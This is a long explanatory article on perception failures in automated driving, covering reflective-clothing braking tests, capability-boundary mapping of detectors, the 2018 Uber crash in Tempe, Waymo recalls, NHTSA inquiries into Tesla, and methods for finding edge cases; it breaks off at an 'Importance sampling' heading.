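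In Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People in Reflective* (2025), Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with special attention to pedestrians at night. Honda said it would analyse the "non-standard" tests to improve future models. Neither company's statement included a promise to fix cars already on the road. Kidd told the site that governments should keep advising pedestrians to wear reflective strips, because drivers can see them.

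### High-visibility clothing by day and by night

Kidd and Spivey put their strips on black cloth rather than the bright fluorescent fabric used in real safety clothing, and left open whether the brighter fabric would solve the problem. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) partly answers this question. AAA tested four newer cars by day and at night, with the dummy in ordinary clothing and in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips, the highest US class of high-visibility clothing. The cars again travelled at 40 km/h, using low beams without street lighting at night.

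Each car made five runs in each setting. The table gives the number of runs in which the car avoided the dummy, and the interaction between high-visibility clothing and darkness.

| Car | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
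| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The Accord neither warned the driver nor braked in any of the five night runs with high-visibility clothing. With ordinary clothing, it braked in three of five night runs. A daytime test would not have revealed this problem. The night-time total for all four cars also obscures it, because avoided collisions rose from 12 in 20 runs with ordinary clothing to 13 with high-visibility clothing.

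Five runs are too few to show whether clothing affects how any single car performs. If clothing had no effect on the Accord, all three runs in which it braked would still fall in the ordinary-clothing group about one time in 12. The Malibu's improvement could also be chance. The Accord result is more convincing alongside the CR-V's, because two Honda models failed to respond to reflective strips in separate tests. But those tests used different cars and different clothing, so the Accord result doesn't replicate the CR-V's.

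The test didn't measure automatic braking alone, because the driver released the accelerator after each warning. In the daytime runs with ordinary clothing, the Tesla never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because its electric motor brakes the car when the driver releases the accelerator. The car hit the dummy in two of the five runs, at about 26 km/h, although AAA describes this slowing as sufficient to avoid impact.

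The problem persisted in October 2026, when the German motoring club ADAC tested six current cars in the dark. *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that all six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary safety vest, but nearly all braked too late or not at all for one in standard reflective workwear. All six detected a child in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when the child wore reflective clothes and a school bag. Only the Mercedes CLA detected a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car.

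The school bag changed the child's outline while the clothing changed its brightness, so the test can't show which caused the failures. ADAC also set a different reference speed for each car, so the cars can't be ranked directly. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. If so, manufacturers could fix many of the cars with an update. Hesse adds that the required test scenarios still don't include such clothing.

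### Mapping where a detector stops being good enough

Track tests use real light and clothing, but they are slow. Kidd and Spivey needed 167 runs to test four outfits and three light levels on three cars, and still had only a few runs per combination. Testing combined conditions in finer detail takes thousands of combinations, which is practical only with edited images or simulation.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, edited all 7,481 labelled images in KITTI, a driving dataset recorded by day. Their method, ALONSO, adds fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels from 0 to 1. It can combine up to three of these, but never rain with falling snow, which gives 4,201 settings. The cars in the images stay the same, so different traffic can't explain a change in score.

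The study scores each detector with F1, which counts both missed vehicles and false detections:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of real vehicles the detector found, FP is the number of false detections and FN is the number of vehicles it missed. A perfect detector scores 1. Li and colleagues required a score of at least 0.65, the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three of their detectors reached in clear images. This threshold isn't a safety target. A detector scores exactly 0.65 if it finds 52 of 100 vehicles and reports 8 false ones, or if it finds 65 and reports 35 false ones.

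Settings that meet this requirement lie inside the detector's capability boundary. The table compares clear images with images at fog 0.5 and low light 1.0. This fog has an extinction coefficient of 0.03 per metre, the same as in the earlier camera and lidar examples.

| Detector | F1, clear | F1, fog 0.5 and low light 1.0 | Settings that meet 0.65, out of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
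| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s scores highest on clear images but is the only detector that fails in the combined fog and darkness, so its clear-weather score would have been a poor basis for choosing a detector for this condition. However, it misses the requirement by only 0.007, and such reversals are uncommon. In 28 of the 4,201 settings, Faster R-CNN meets the requirement and YOLO11s fails, while the opposite happens in 769.

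In one street view, YOLO11s passed with fog at 0.25 and also with low light at 0.25. With both, it found one of four vehicles and its F1 fell to 0.40. Fog and low light may have reduced F1 without interacting. If the score was 1.0 in clear air and 0.67 with either condition alone, adding the two losses would give a combined score of about 0.33, which is lower than the measured 0.40. In that case, a tester could have predicted the failure from the separate scores, but not from a record of two passes.

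A score based on four vehicles is also unstable. In the same weather, YOLO11s found two of the four vehicles in the frames just before and after, which gave an F1 of 0.67 and a pass. Across consecutive frames in the dataset, the result switched between pass and fail in 11% of clear pairs and about 17% of pairs with this mild fog and darkness.

### How a Gaussian process chooses the next test

Testing every combination of three kinds of weather at nine levels each takes 9³ = 729 tests per detector, and each test runs the detector on every image. ALONSO reduces the number of tests with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a smooth surface from a few measured points. The method assumes that similar settings give similar scores. With the study's length scale of 0.24 and the usual correlation formula, the correlation between scores is about 0.87 for settings one level apart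 and about 0.11 for settings four levels apart.

For each untested setting, the process gives an estimated score μ and a standard deviation s. The chance that the detector meets the requirement is then

p = Φ((μ − 0.65) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the pass or fail decision is. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. ALONSO adds it up over all untested settings and chooses the test that should reduce the total most.

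Li and colleagues give an example with YOLO11s, fog and low light. After seven tests, the estimated score at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875 was 0.658 with a standard deviation of 0.078, so the chance of a pass was 54%. Testing there would remove 0.25 of uncertainty at that setting and an expected 1.28 at all the others combined. Most of the value of a test therefore lies in what it reveals about neighbouring settings, and a very uncertain setting can be a poor choice if testing it would reveal little about the rest. The measured score was 0.643, a fail, and the process updated its surface before choosing the next setting.

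The search stops when no more than 10% of all settings remain ambiguous for three updates in a row. In the three-weather cases where a detector passed some settings and failed others, the search took an average of 69.28 tests, less than a tenth of the full 729. In 188 of 190 trials, the resulting map misclassified at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones.

In each of the other two trials, Faster R-CNN failed at only a few settings, six in one and thirteen in the other, and the map marked one of them as a pass. Testers looking for edge cases most need to find such small pockets of failure, but testing that stops based on the share of ambiguous settings can miss them. The smoothness assumption adds to this risk because a sudden drop between two tested points may not show up at either.

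An older rule for choosing tests, called expected feasibility, is also efficient. It stopped after 68.15 tests on average, slightly sooner than ALONSO, but met both error limits in only 174 of the 190 trials. Random choice used about 112 tests on average and met both limits in only 44 trials. Most of the saving seems to come from concentrating tests on the boundary, while ALONSO's particular rule seems to add a smaller gain in reliability.

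The finished surface also shows how much margin a detector has. With fog, low light and rain all at one third, the surface predicted an F1 of 0.687 for YOLO11s, and a separate test measured 0.680. The nearest point on the boundary was 0.16 away on the 0-to-1 scale, so conditions little more than one level worse could be enough to make the detector fail.

### Using one detector's boundary for another

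A map of one detector is much less accurate when reused for another. In tests by Li and colleagues at settings between the nine levels, a detector's own map gave the wrong decision in 0.95% of cases, while a map of another detector did so in 34.50%.

Much of that error comes from the detectors' different overall levels. RT-DETR-L starts only slightly above the requirement, so another detector's map will wrongly mark it as passing in many settings. When Li and colleagues combined tests from all three detectors and shifted the shared map up or down for each one, the error fell to 12.32% with the same number of tests, and to 5.22% with three times as many. The remaining error shows that the detectors also respond differently to particular kinds of weather.

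The three detectors have quite different designs, so two versions of the same detector would probably have more similar boundaries. A developer who retrains a detector still needs to run some new tests before relying on the old map.

Reusing a map on a new scene is also difficult. Li and colleagues predicted the boundary for a new image from similar images recorded on the same drive. Their predictions were correct for 77.76% of weather settings without testing the new image, and for 81.95% after four tests. After those four tests, they still predicted success in 16% of the settings where the detector failed.

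These figures depend on having very similar images to compare with. In a simpler version that copied the result from the most similar image, the error was 24% when the researchers held out single frames at random. It rose to 39% when they held out a continuous stretch of the drive, which was no better than using the drive's average. A car on an unfamiliar road would be closer to the second case.

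### What edited weather leaves out

The boundaries apply to edited images, and a darkened daytime photograph differs from one taken at night. At night, headlights and street lamps light a scene from different directions, wet roads reflect their light, and the camera's readings contain more noise. A real camera may also be behind a wet windscreen. The edits rely on distances that software estimated from single images, so an error in a distance puts the wrong amount of fog in front of a car.

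Results for combined weather need more caution than results for single conditions. Earlier researchers checked artificial rain by asking people how realistic it looked, and artificial fog by measuring whether it helped detectors on real roads. Those checks don't show that the edits are realistic when fog, rain and darkness occur together, so a measured interaction could come partly from how the software combines the edits. Li and colleagues leave open whether their boundaries hold for natural weather on a new route.

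The study also covers only cars, vans and trucks, and it varies the weather but not the objects, so its maps don't show how a dark coat or a reflective strip would move the boundary for a pedestrian. The same method could include clothing as a fourth condition, but giving it nine levels would raise the full grid from 729 settings to 6,561. A tester could check a few settings near the predicted boundary on a track at night, using a physical dummy in real clothing.

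## How a perception error becomes a wrong driving response

A car can avoid a crash even if its detector often fails in fog and darkness, because the detector processes many images a second and may find a pedestrian in the next frame after missing them in one. A car can also detect an object several seconds ahead and still hit it. The outcome depends on the software that tracks objects over time, determines which ones matter and chooses when to brake. Some cars also check whether their sensors have become unreliable.

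### Following an object from frame to frame

A tracker predicts where each object should be in the next frame from its last known position and velocity. It then looks for a detection near that point and corrects the prediction:

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the measurements are noisy. Suppose the tracker predicts that a pedestrian is 3.0 metres to the right of the car's path, the detector measures 2.8 metres, and K is 0.4. The new estimate is 2.92 metres. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, the tracker can briefly use its prediction alone, so the miss does little harm.

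Many trackers require several detections before accepting a new object. If the rule is three detections in five frames, a detector that finds a pedestrian in 70% of frames meets the rule about 84% of the time. At 30%, it meets the rule only 16% of the time. At ten frames per second, five frames take half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time.

These percentages hold only if misses in different frames are independent. A coat that is too dark for the detector in one frame will probably be too dark in the next, so a real detector may miss the same pedestrian many times in a row.

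Measuring velocity also takes time. If each position is typically wrong by 0.2 metres, a velocity calculated from two frames a tenth of a second apart has an error of about √2 × 0.2 / 0.1, or 2.8 metres per second. That is twice walking speed, so two frames aren't enough to show whether the pedestrian is moving. With positions one second apart, the error falls to 0.28 metres per second. A tracker that discards an object's history has to start again with the larger error.

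### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much this history matters. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's developmental automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The road was dry and had street lighting. The woman wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. NTSB investigators found that visibility at the site was much better than the car's video suggests, where she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, and its lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The table shows how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

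| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
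| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software predicted the woman's path without using her earlier positions. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction therefore placed her outside the car's path. The planner then computed a path around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later that path would no longer avoid her.

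The road layout in the NTSB report implies that she walked roughly 9 metres in those 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second. Her movement was simple enough that one second of continuous tracking would probably have shown that she was heading for the car's lane.

The report is less clear about why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for them crossing between crosswalks. That omission can explain why the software predicted the wrong path, but it doesn't obviously explain the wrong classification. The dark coat or the bicycle may have caused the misclassification, but the published log doesn't isolate the effect of either.

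Uber's test fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators reported occasional pedestrians crossing mid-block, so the situation was hardly exotic.

### Why the Uber car did not brake

The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster build-up of braking than it allowed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to allow time for it to verify the hazard and for the human operator to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

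The emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. Based on its recorded speeds, it was then about 22 metres from the woman. The distance needed to stop is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At the car's own deceleration limit of 7 metres per second squared, that distance is about 27 metres, so it couldn't stop in time.

Once the second had passed, the software would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent a collision. Braking could no longer prevent one, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. It hit the woman at about 39 mph.

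Removing the delay alone would have changed little. Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. With both limits in place, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The earlier loss of her motion history delayed the car's response by far longer.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better. In Volvo's simulations with the system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car often gave her enough time to walk clear. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also staged the scene on a closed course, where the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. Uber had disabled the system during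 automated driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also phased out the braking delay. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators it estimated that the new version would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

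The operator was supposed to be the last safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up with about 1 second left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and respond. It also faulted Uber for removing the second operator from its cars and rarely checking the remaining one's behavior. The log is convincing evidence of how the software failed, but that failure was only one cause of the death.

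### Deciding whether an object matters

A car that avoided every object would brake for leaves, plastic bags and clouds of steam, so a planner needs to estimate how harmful a collision would be. In an invented example, the planner multiplies the chance of hitting an object by a damage score, and steers away if the result is higher than a penalty of 5 for the manoeuvre. If the chance is 50%, a bag with a damage score of 1 gives 0.5 and a pole with a score of 100 gives 50, so the car steers around the pole but not the bag. If the perception system wrongly gives the pole a score of 2, the result is 1 and the car does not steer away.

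Something like this may have happened in Phoenix on 21 May 2024, when an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. Waymo recalled the software of 672 cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
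- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object near the pole would have made the car steer away.

If each condition is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and only one leads to the collision. A tester can cover every pair of conditions with as few as five combinations and still miss that one. Ordinary driving could also hide the problem, because a car might safely pass many poles with low damage scores while the map or a nearby object kept it away from them.

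Waymo doesn't explain in the filing how it calculates a damage score or why this pole received a low one. The form's field for the cause is marked "not reported". The pole's material, its narrow shape or a gap in the training data could be responsible. Waymo updated both the software and the map within about two weeks, so the record doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

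A second recall involved Waymo cars that had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to the detection, without specifying which. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions, and Waymo told it of nine more. The collisions happened between December 2022 and December 2024, and nobody was hurt.

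A hanging chain is thin enough to fit between lidar beams, so the sensors could plausibly miss it. But a car could also detect a chain and treat it as harmless, as may have happened with the pole. The filing doesn't break down the 16 collisions by cause, so they can't all be counted as missed detections.

Waymo said a November 2024 software release made these collisions much less likely. The last collision in the filing happened on 11 December, after the rollout began but before it had reached all the cars. The filing doesn't identify the software in that car, so we can learn little from the collision about how well the update worked.

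### Detecting flood water and driving on

In May 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 cars that could detect a hazard but respond to it wrongly. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop for a lane that it had detected as possibly impassable. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

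Flood water is hard to handle because the right response depends on its depth, which a camera or lidar has trouble measuring through a muddy or reflective surface. Stopping on a fast road is also risky because another driver may hit the car from behind. These may be reasons for the design, but Waymo did not give them. The filing shows that the system detected the water and responded inadequately, but not whether it misjudged the depth or followed a rule that was too permissive.

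On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way can reduce the danger quickly, before engineers have fixed the software, but it relies on predicting where the water will be. A car could still encounter a sudden flood in an unexpected place.

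Later recalls involved mistakes about what a scene meant rather than how it reflected light. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. The company said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

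Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports two more recalls in November. One again concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before its view of the officer was temporarily blocked. Retaining an instruction after losing sight of the officer resembles the tracking problem in Tempe.

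### Knowing when the sensors have become unreliable

Sometimes the car can't detect the hazard at all, and its best defence is degradation detection, which means detecting when its perception is impaired. The software may measure the contrast and sharpness of the image, check how far away it can still find lane markings, or use a model trained on examples of fog, glare and dirt. It can then warn the driver, slow the car or hand over control.

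The software can't rely on an empty list of objects to detect a perception failure, because the road may just be clear. It also has to warn the driver early. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph and its driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. The car covers 73 metres in that time and another 60 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared, for a total of 133 metres. If fog hides a stopped vehicle until it is 100 metres away, a warning triggered by that vehicle comes too late, so the fog itself has to trigger the warning.

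### The inquiry into Tesla's visibility warnings

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only Level 2 system, performs when visibility is poor. The inquiry, PE24031, started with four crashes and grew to nine, in which one person died and another was injured. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

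NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing notice for the first phase, reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

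Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. The analysis implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. In March, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and the updated versions, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents.

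On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also claimed a more fundamental solution, a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If the term means that the network uses raw sensor readings, this might preserve faint differences, but it could not restore saturated pixels or contrast already lost in fog or dust.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description of the feature, its test results and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. A 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, the alert may annoy drivers less, but it is also easier to miss. NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain these changes.

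NHTSA suspects some of the drivers didn't realise that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla to explain several public statements, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this have little reason to watch more closely when fog appears.

In the same letter, NHTSA requests all material related to Tesla's internal "Radar Saves Us" document. The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can say what the document shows without seeing its contents.

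Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA granted a partial extension on 6 August (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. The inquiry appears to have still been open in early December 2026.

The record so far is good evidence that the warnings were late or absent in several crashes. It doesn't show that an earlier warning or a radar would have prevented any particular crash, and NHTSA has not yet found that a defect exists.

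Nine crashes also don't give a crash rate. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes. The agency has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures won't show how many miles the cars drove in fog or glare.

### Braking for nothing

A car that brakes on weaker evidence also brakes more often for objects that don't exist, an error often called phantom braking. The invented example below quantifies this trade-off. It assumes a detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for an empty road, 3 for a pedestrian in clear air and 2 for a pedestrian in fog.

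| Threshold for braking | Empty scenes in which the car brakes | Pedestrians missed in clear air | Pedestrians missed in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% | 84% |

To reduce both kinds of error, the developer has to move the scores for pedestrians and empty roads further apart, for instance with a better sensor, more training data or evidence from several frames. Fog brings the scores closer together, so a threshold that works in clear air can perform badly in fog.

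In theory, a car should brake when the expected harm of not braking is greater. If p is the probability that the object is real, this means braking when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

where C_false is the harm from braking for nothing and C_miss is the harm from failing to brake for a real object. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 0.1%. But at that threshold, a car facing 1,000 borderline cases would brake for nothing in about 999 of them. Few drivers would tolerate this, and a detector's scores are seldom accurate enough to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Developers therefore tend to demand stronger evidence or, as Uber did, add a delay.

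Tesla drivers have complained about unexpected braking for years. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected slowing while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on. This slowing is separate from automatic emergency braking. When NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years and about 25,900 reports, with duplicates removed.

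According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a typical complaint described a car on a fast road losing 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds, with no vehicle ahead to explain it. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the agency identified no collisions.

The absence of collisions is plausible. If the driver behind brakes in the same way after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. A loss of 20 mph with a delay of 1.5 seconds shortens the gap by about 13 metres. At 65 mph, a car following two seconds behind has a gap of 58 metres, but a tailgater half a second behind has only about 15 metres, which leaves very little margin.

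The shadows suggest a perception error, but drivers' complaints can't confirm what the software detected. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data coincided with the company's removal of radar in mid-2021. Radar may have been preventing some false braking, but the timing doesn't prove it, because the software also changed and complaints rose whenever the problem was in the news.

NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low and reports had become rare. It counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

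Tesla had released updates in early 2022 to reduce unexpected braking, but the complaint figures alone don't show how the company reduced it. A better detector would reduce false braking without missing more real objects. A higher threshold would also reduce complaints, but the car would miss more objects in glare or fog. In its July letter for the visibility inquiry, NHTSA asked Tesla for figures that could distinguish between these explanations. For every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, it wants the numbers of correct detections, false detections and misses, and any trade-off Tesla observed between them.

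## How testers search for unknown edge cases

Drivers' complaints and crash reports reveal an edge case only after cars have encountered it on public roads. Testers would rather find it earlier, but they can't try every possible scene. If a tester describes a street with ten factors, such as clothing, road surface, light and rain, and gives each factor four levels, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Trying each combination once on a track, at one run every ten minutes, day and night, would take about 20 years.

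*A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between detecting unusual cases in existing recordings and generating new ones, for example in simulation. Either approach can start from data or from experts' knowledge of what might go wrong.

### Covering every pair and triple of conditions

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of levels of any two factors appears at least once. Stricter versions do the same for any three or four factors. The array below covers every pair for four factors with two levels each.

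| Test | Coat | Road | Light | Beside the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pale | Dry | Day | Nothing |
| 2 | Pale | Wet | Dusk | Bright sign |
| 3 | Dark | Dry | Dusk | Bright sign |
| 4 | Dark | Wet | Day | Bright sign |
| 5 | Dark | Wet | Dusk | Nothing |

Five tests cover every pair of conditions, replacing the full 16, and NIST notes that no smaller array can do this here. But none of the five combines a dark coat, a wet road, dusk and a bright sign, so the array would miss a failure that needs all four, like the one behind Waymo's collision with the pole.

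With ten factors at four levels, there are 45 pairs of factors and 16 combinations of levels for each pair, or 720 in total. One test includes 45 of them, so covering all 720 takes at least 16 tests. The same reasoning gives at least 64 tests for triples. Reaching these minimums would require that no combination ever appears twice, which is impossible with ten factors. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, show that 16 tests are enough for at most five four-level factors, and 64 for at most six. For ten factors, they give these bounds:

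| The tests include every combination of | Minimum by simple counting | Proven minimum | Smallest array known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Three factors | 64 | 76 | 112 |
| Four factors | 256 | 304 | 508 |

Later covering arrays may be smaller. Colbourn maintained the standard tables of the smallest known sizes until 2025, when they disappeared from his university's website after he retired. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes software that rebuilds many of the arrays.

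An array of 112 tests saves much work, but it can still miss a failure that needs four factors. Any four factors have 256 combinations of levels, and 112 tests can include at most 112 of them. If the tester assigns the levels at random, the array has at most a 44% chance of including the one combination that causes the failure. For the 24-test array, the chance is at most 9%.

Testing a combination doesn't guarantee that the problem will show up. A car that fails in one run out of five has an 80% chance of passing a single run. A failure can also lie between two tested levels, as when a wet road is exactly as bright as a dark coat. When a test fails, the tester still has to find out which factors caused the failure, usually by changing them one at a time and rerunning the test.

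Colbourn and colleagues also describe looser arrays for cases where even the smallest ordinary covering array needs too many tests. With ten factors at four levels each, 12 tests can be enough to match at least two of the three settings in every triple. Such an array would be a poor choice for the dusk pedestrian, because testers may learn nothing about dusk from a test with a dark coat on a wet road at noon. A covering array also fixes all its tests in advance, whereas ALONSO chooses each test using the results so far.

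### Mining fleet recordings

A covering array can include only the factors that a tester thought of, but recordings from a fleet may contain things nobody expected. Rahmani and colleagues mention the arrival of e-scooters as a situation that was new rather than rare. People can't watch every hour of driving, so software has to select the scenes they should review. It can do this in the car, which avoids storing ordinary scenes, or later on stored data, which allows a more thorough search but only of the scenes the car kept.

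Testers can find edge cases by looking for disagreements between sensors. If the lidar detects an object and the camera's detector finds nothing there, the software can save the scene for a person to check. The software can also use later detections to find earlier misses. If a car first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, the software can trace the pedestrian back through the recording to find earlier images in which the detector missed them.

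Other software gives each scene a surprise score, such as

S = −ln p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of scene x according to a model of ordinary driving. A condition that appears in one scene in twenty scores 3.0. If dark clothing, a wet road and dusk each have this frequency and are independent, the three together score 9.0. Software that scores each condition separately would never get above 3.0, so it could overlook the combination.

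A scene with a high score is unusual but not necessarily dangerous. A carnival float may score very high even though the car stops for it without difficulty. A dangerous scene can also score low. If a pedestrian in a dark coat blends into a wet road, the image looks almost like one of an empty street, and the software may rate it as ordinary.

Testers can find things the sensors missed by reviewing scenes where a human driver braked for something the car did not report. Developers can also run new software silently while a person drives and look for moments when the software would have acted differently. But people brake for many reasons, including impatience and caution, so reviewers have to discard many false leads. Interventions also depend on an attentive driver, which the Uber car in Tempe lacked and driverless taxis do not have.

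The main weakness of looking for disagreement between sensors is that it cannot find an object that all of them missed. In the earlier example, where each sensor misses 1% of objects and all three miss together in 0.1% of cases, disagreement can reveal at most 90% of the camera's misses. The other 10% are the most dangerous, because no other sensor can make up for them, and they do not appear in any sensor's list of objects. If the car passes the object without hitting it and nobody intervenes, the recording looks like a normal drive.

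Developers can reduce this blind spot by having people label a random sample of recordings without seeing the detector's output. This labeling is slow, and a person may also overlook an object that the camera barely recorded.

### What the datasets contain

Public datasets let researchers test on rare cases without a fleet of their own. CODA, released in 2022, has 1,500 real driving scenes with an average of about four unusual objects in each. Detectors trained on ordinary driving data found few of these objects, with an average recall of at most 12.8%. CODA identified many of the objects by clustering lidar points, so it probably contains few that lidar struggles to detect.

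Datasets of adverse conditions have gaps too. In their 2025 survey, Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues marked which conditions 36 driving datasets include.

| Condition | Datasets that include it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Night | 33 |
| Rain | 32 |
| Fog | 6 |
| Snow | 6 |
| Wet road or surroundings | 5 |
| Glare, including low sun | 3 |

Only one of the 36 datasets, Adver-City, is marked for both glare and wet conditions, and it comes from a simulator. A researcher looking for real images of low sun on a wet road would therefore find no dataset marked for both.

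The low count for wet conditions probably reflects missing labels more than a lack of wet roads. Most of the 32 datasets with rain must also show wet surfaces, but without a label, a tester can't select those images or calculate a detector's score on them.

These counts are only a rough guide. The survey includes these datasets in its comparison because they contain adverse conditions, so driving datasets in general probably cover fewer of them. Several of the 36 add questions and answers to the same nuScenes recordings, so they aren't independent evidence of coverage. The survey also lists RoScenes as including night and rain, but elsewhere describes it as limited to sunny conditions.

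A dataset marked as covering two conditions may not show them in the same image. It could have thousands of images of night and thousands of rain but very few of rain at night. Testers need counts for each combination, along with labels for clothing and surface materials.

### Importance sampling

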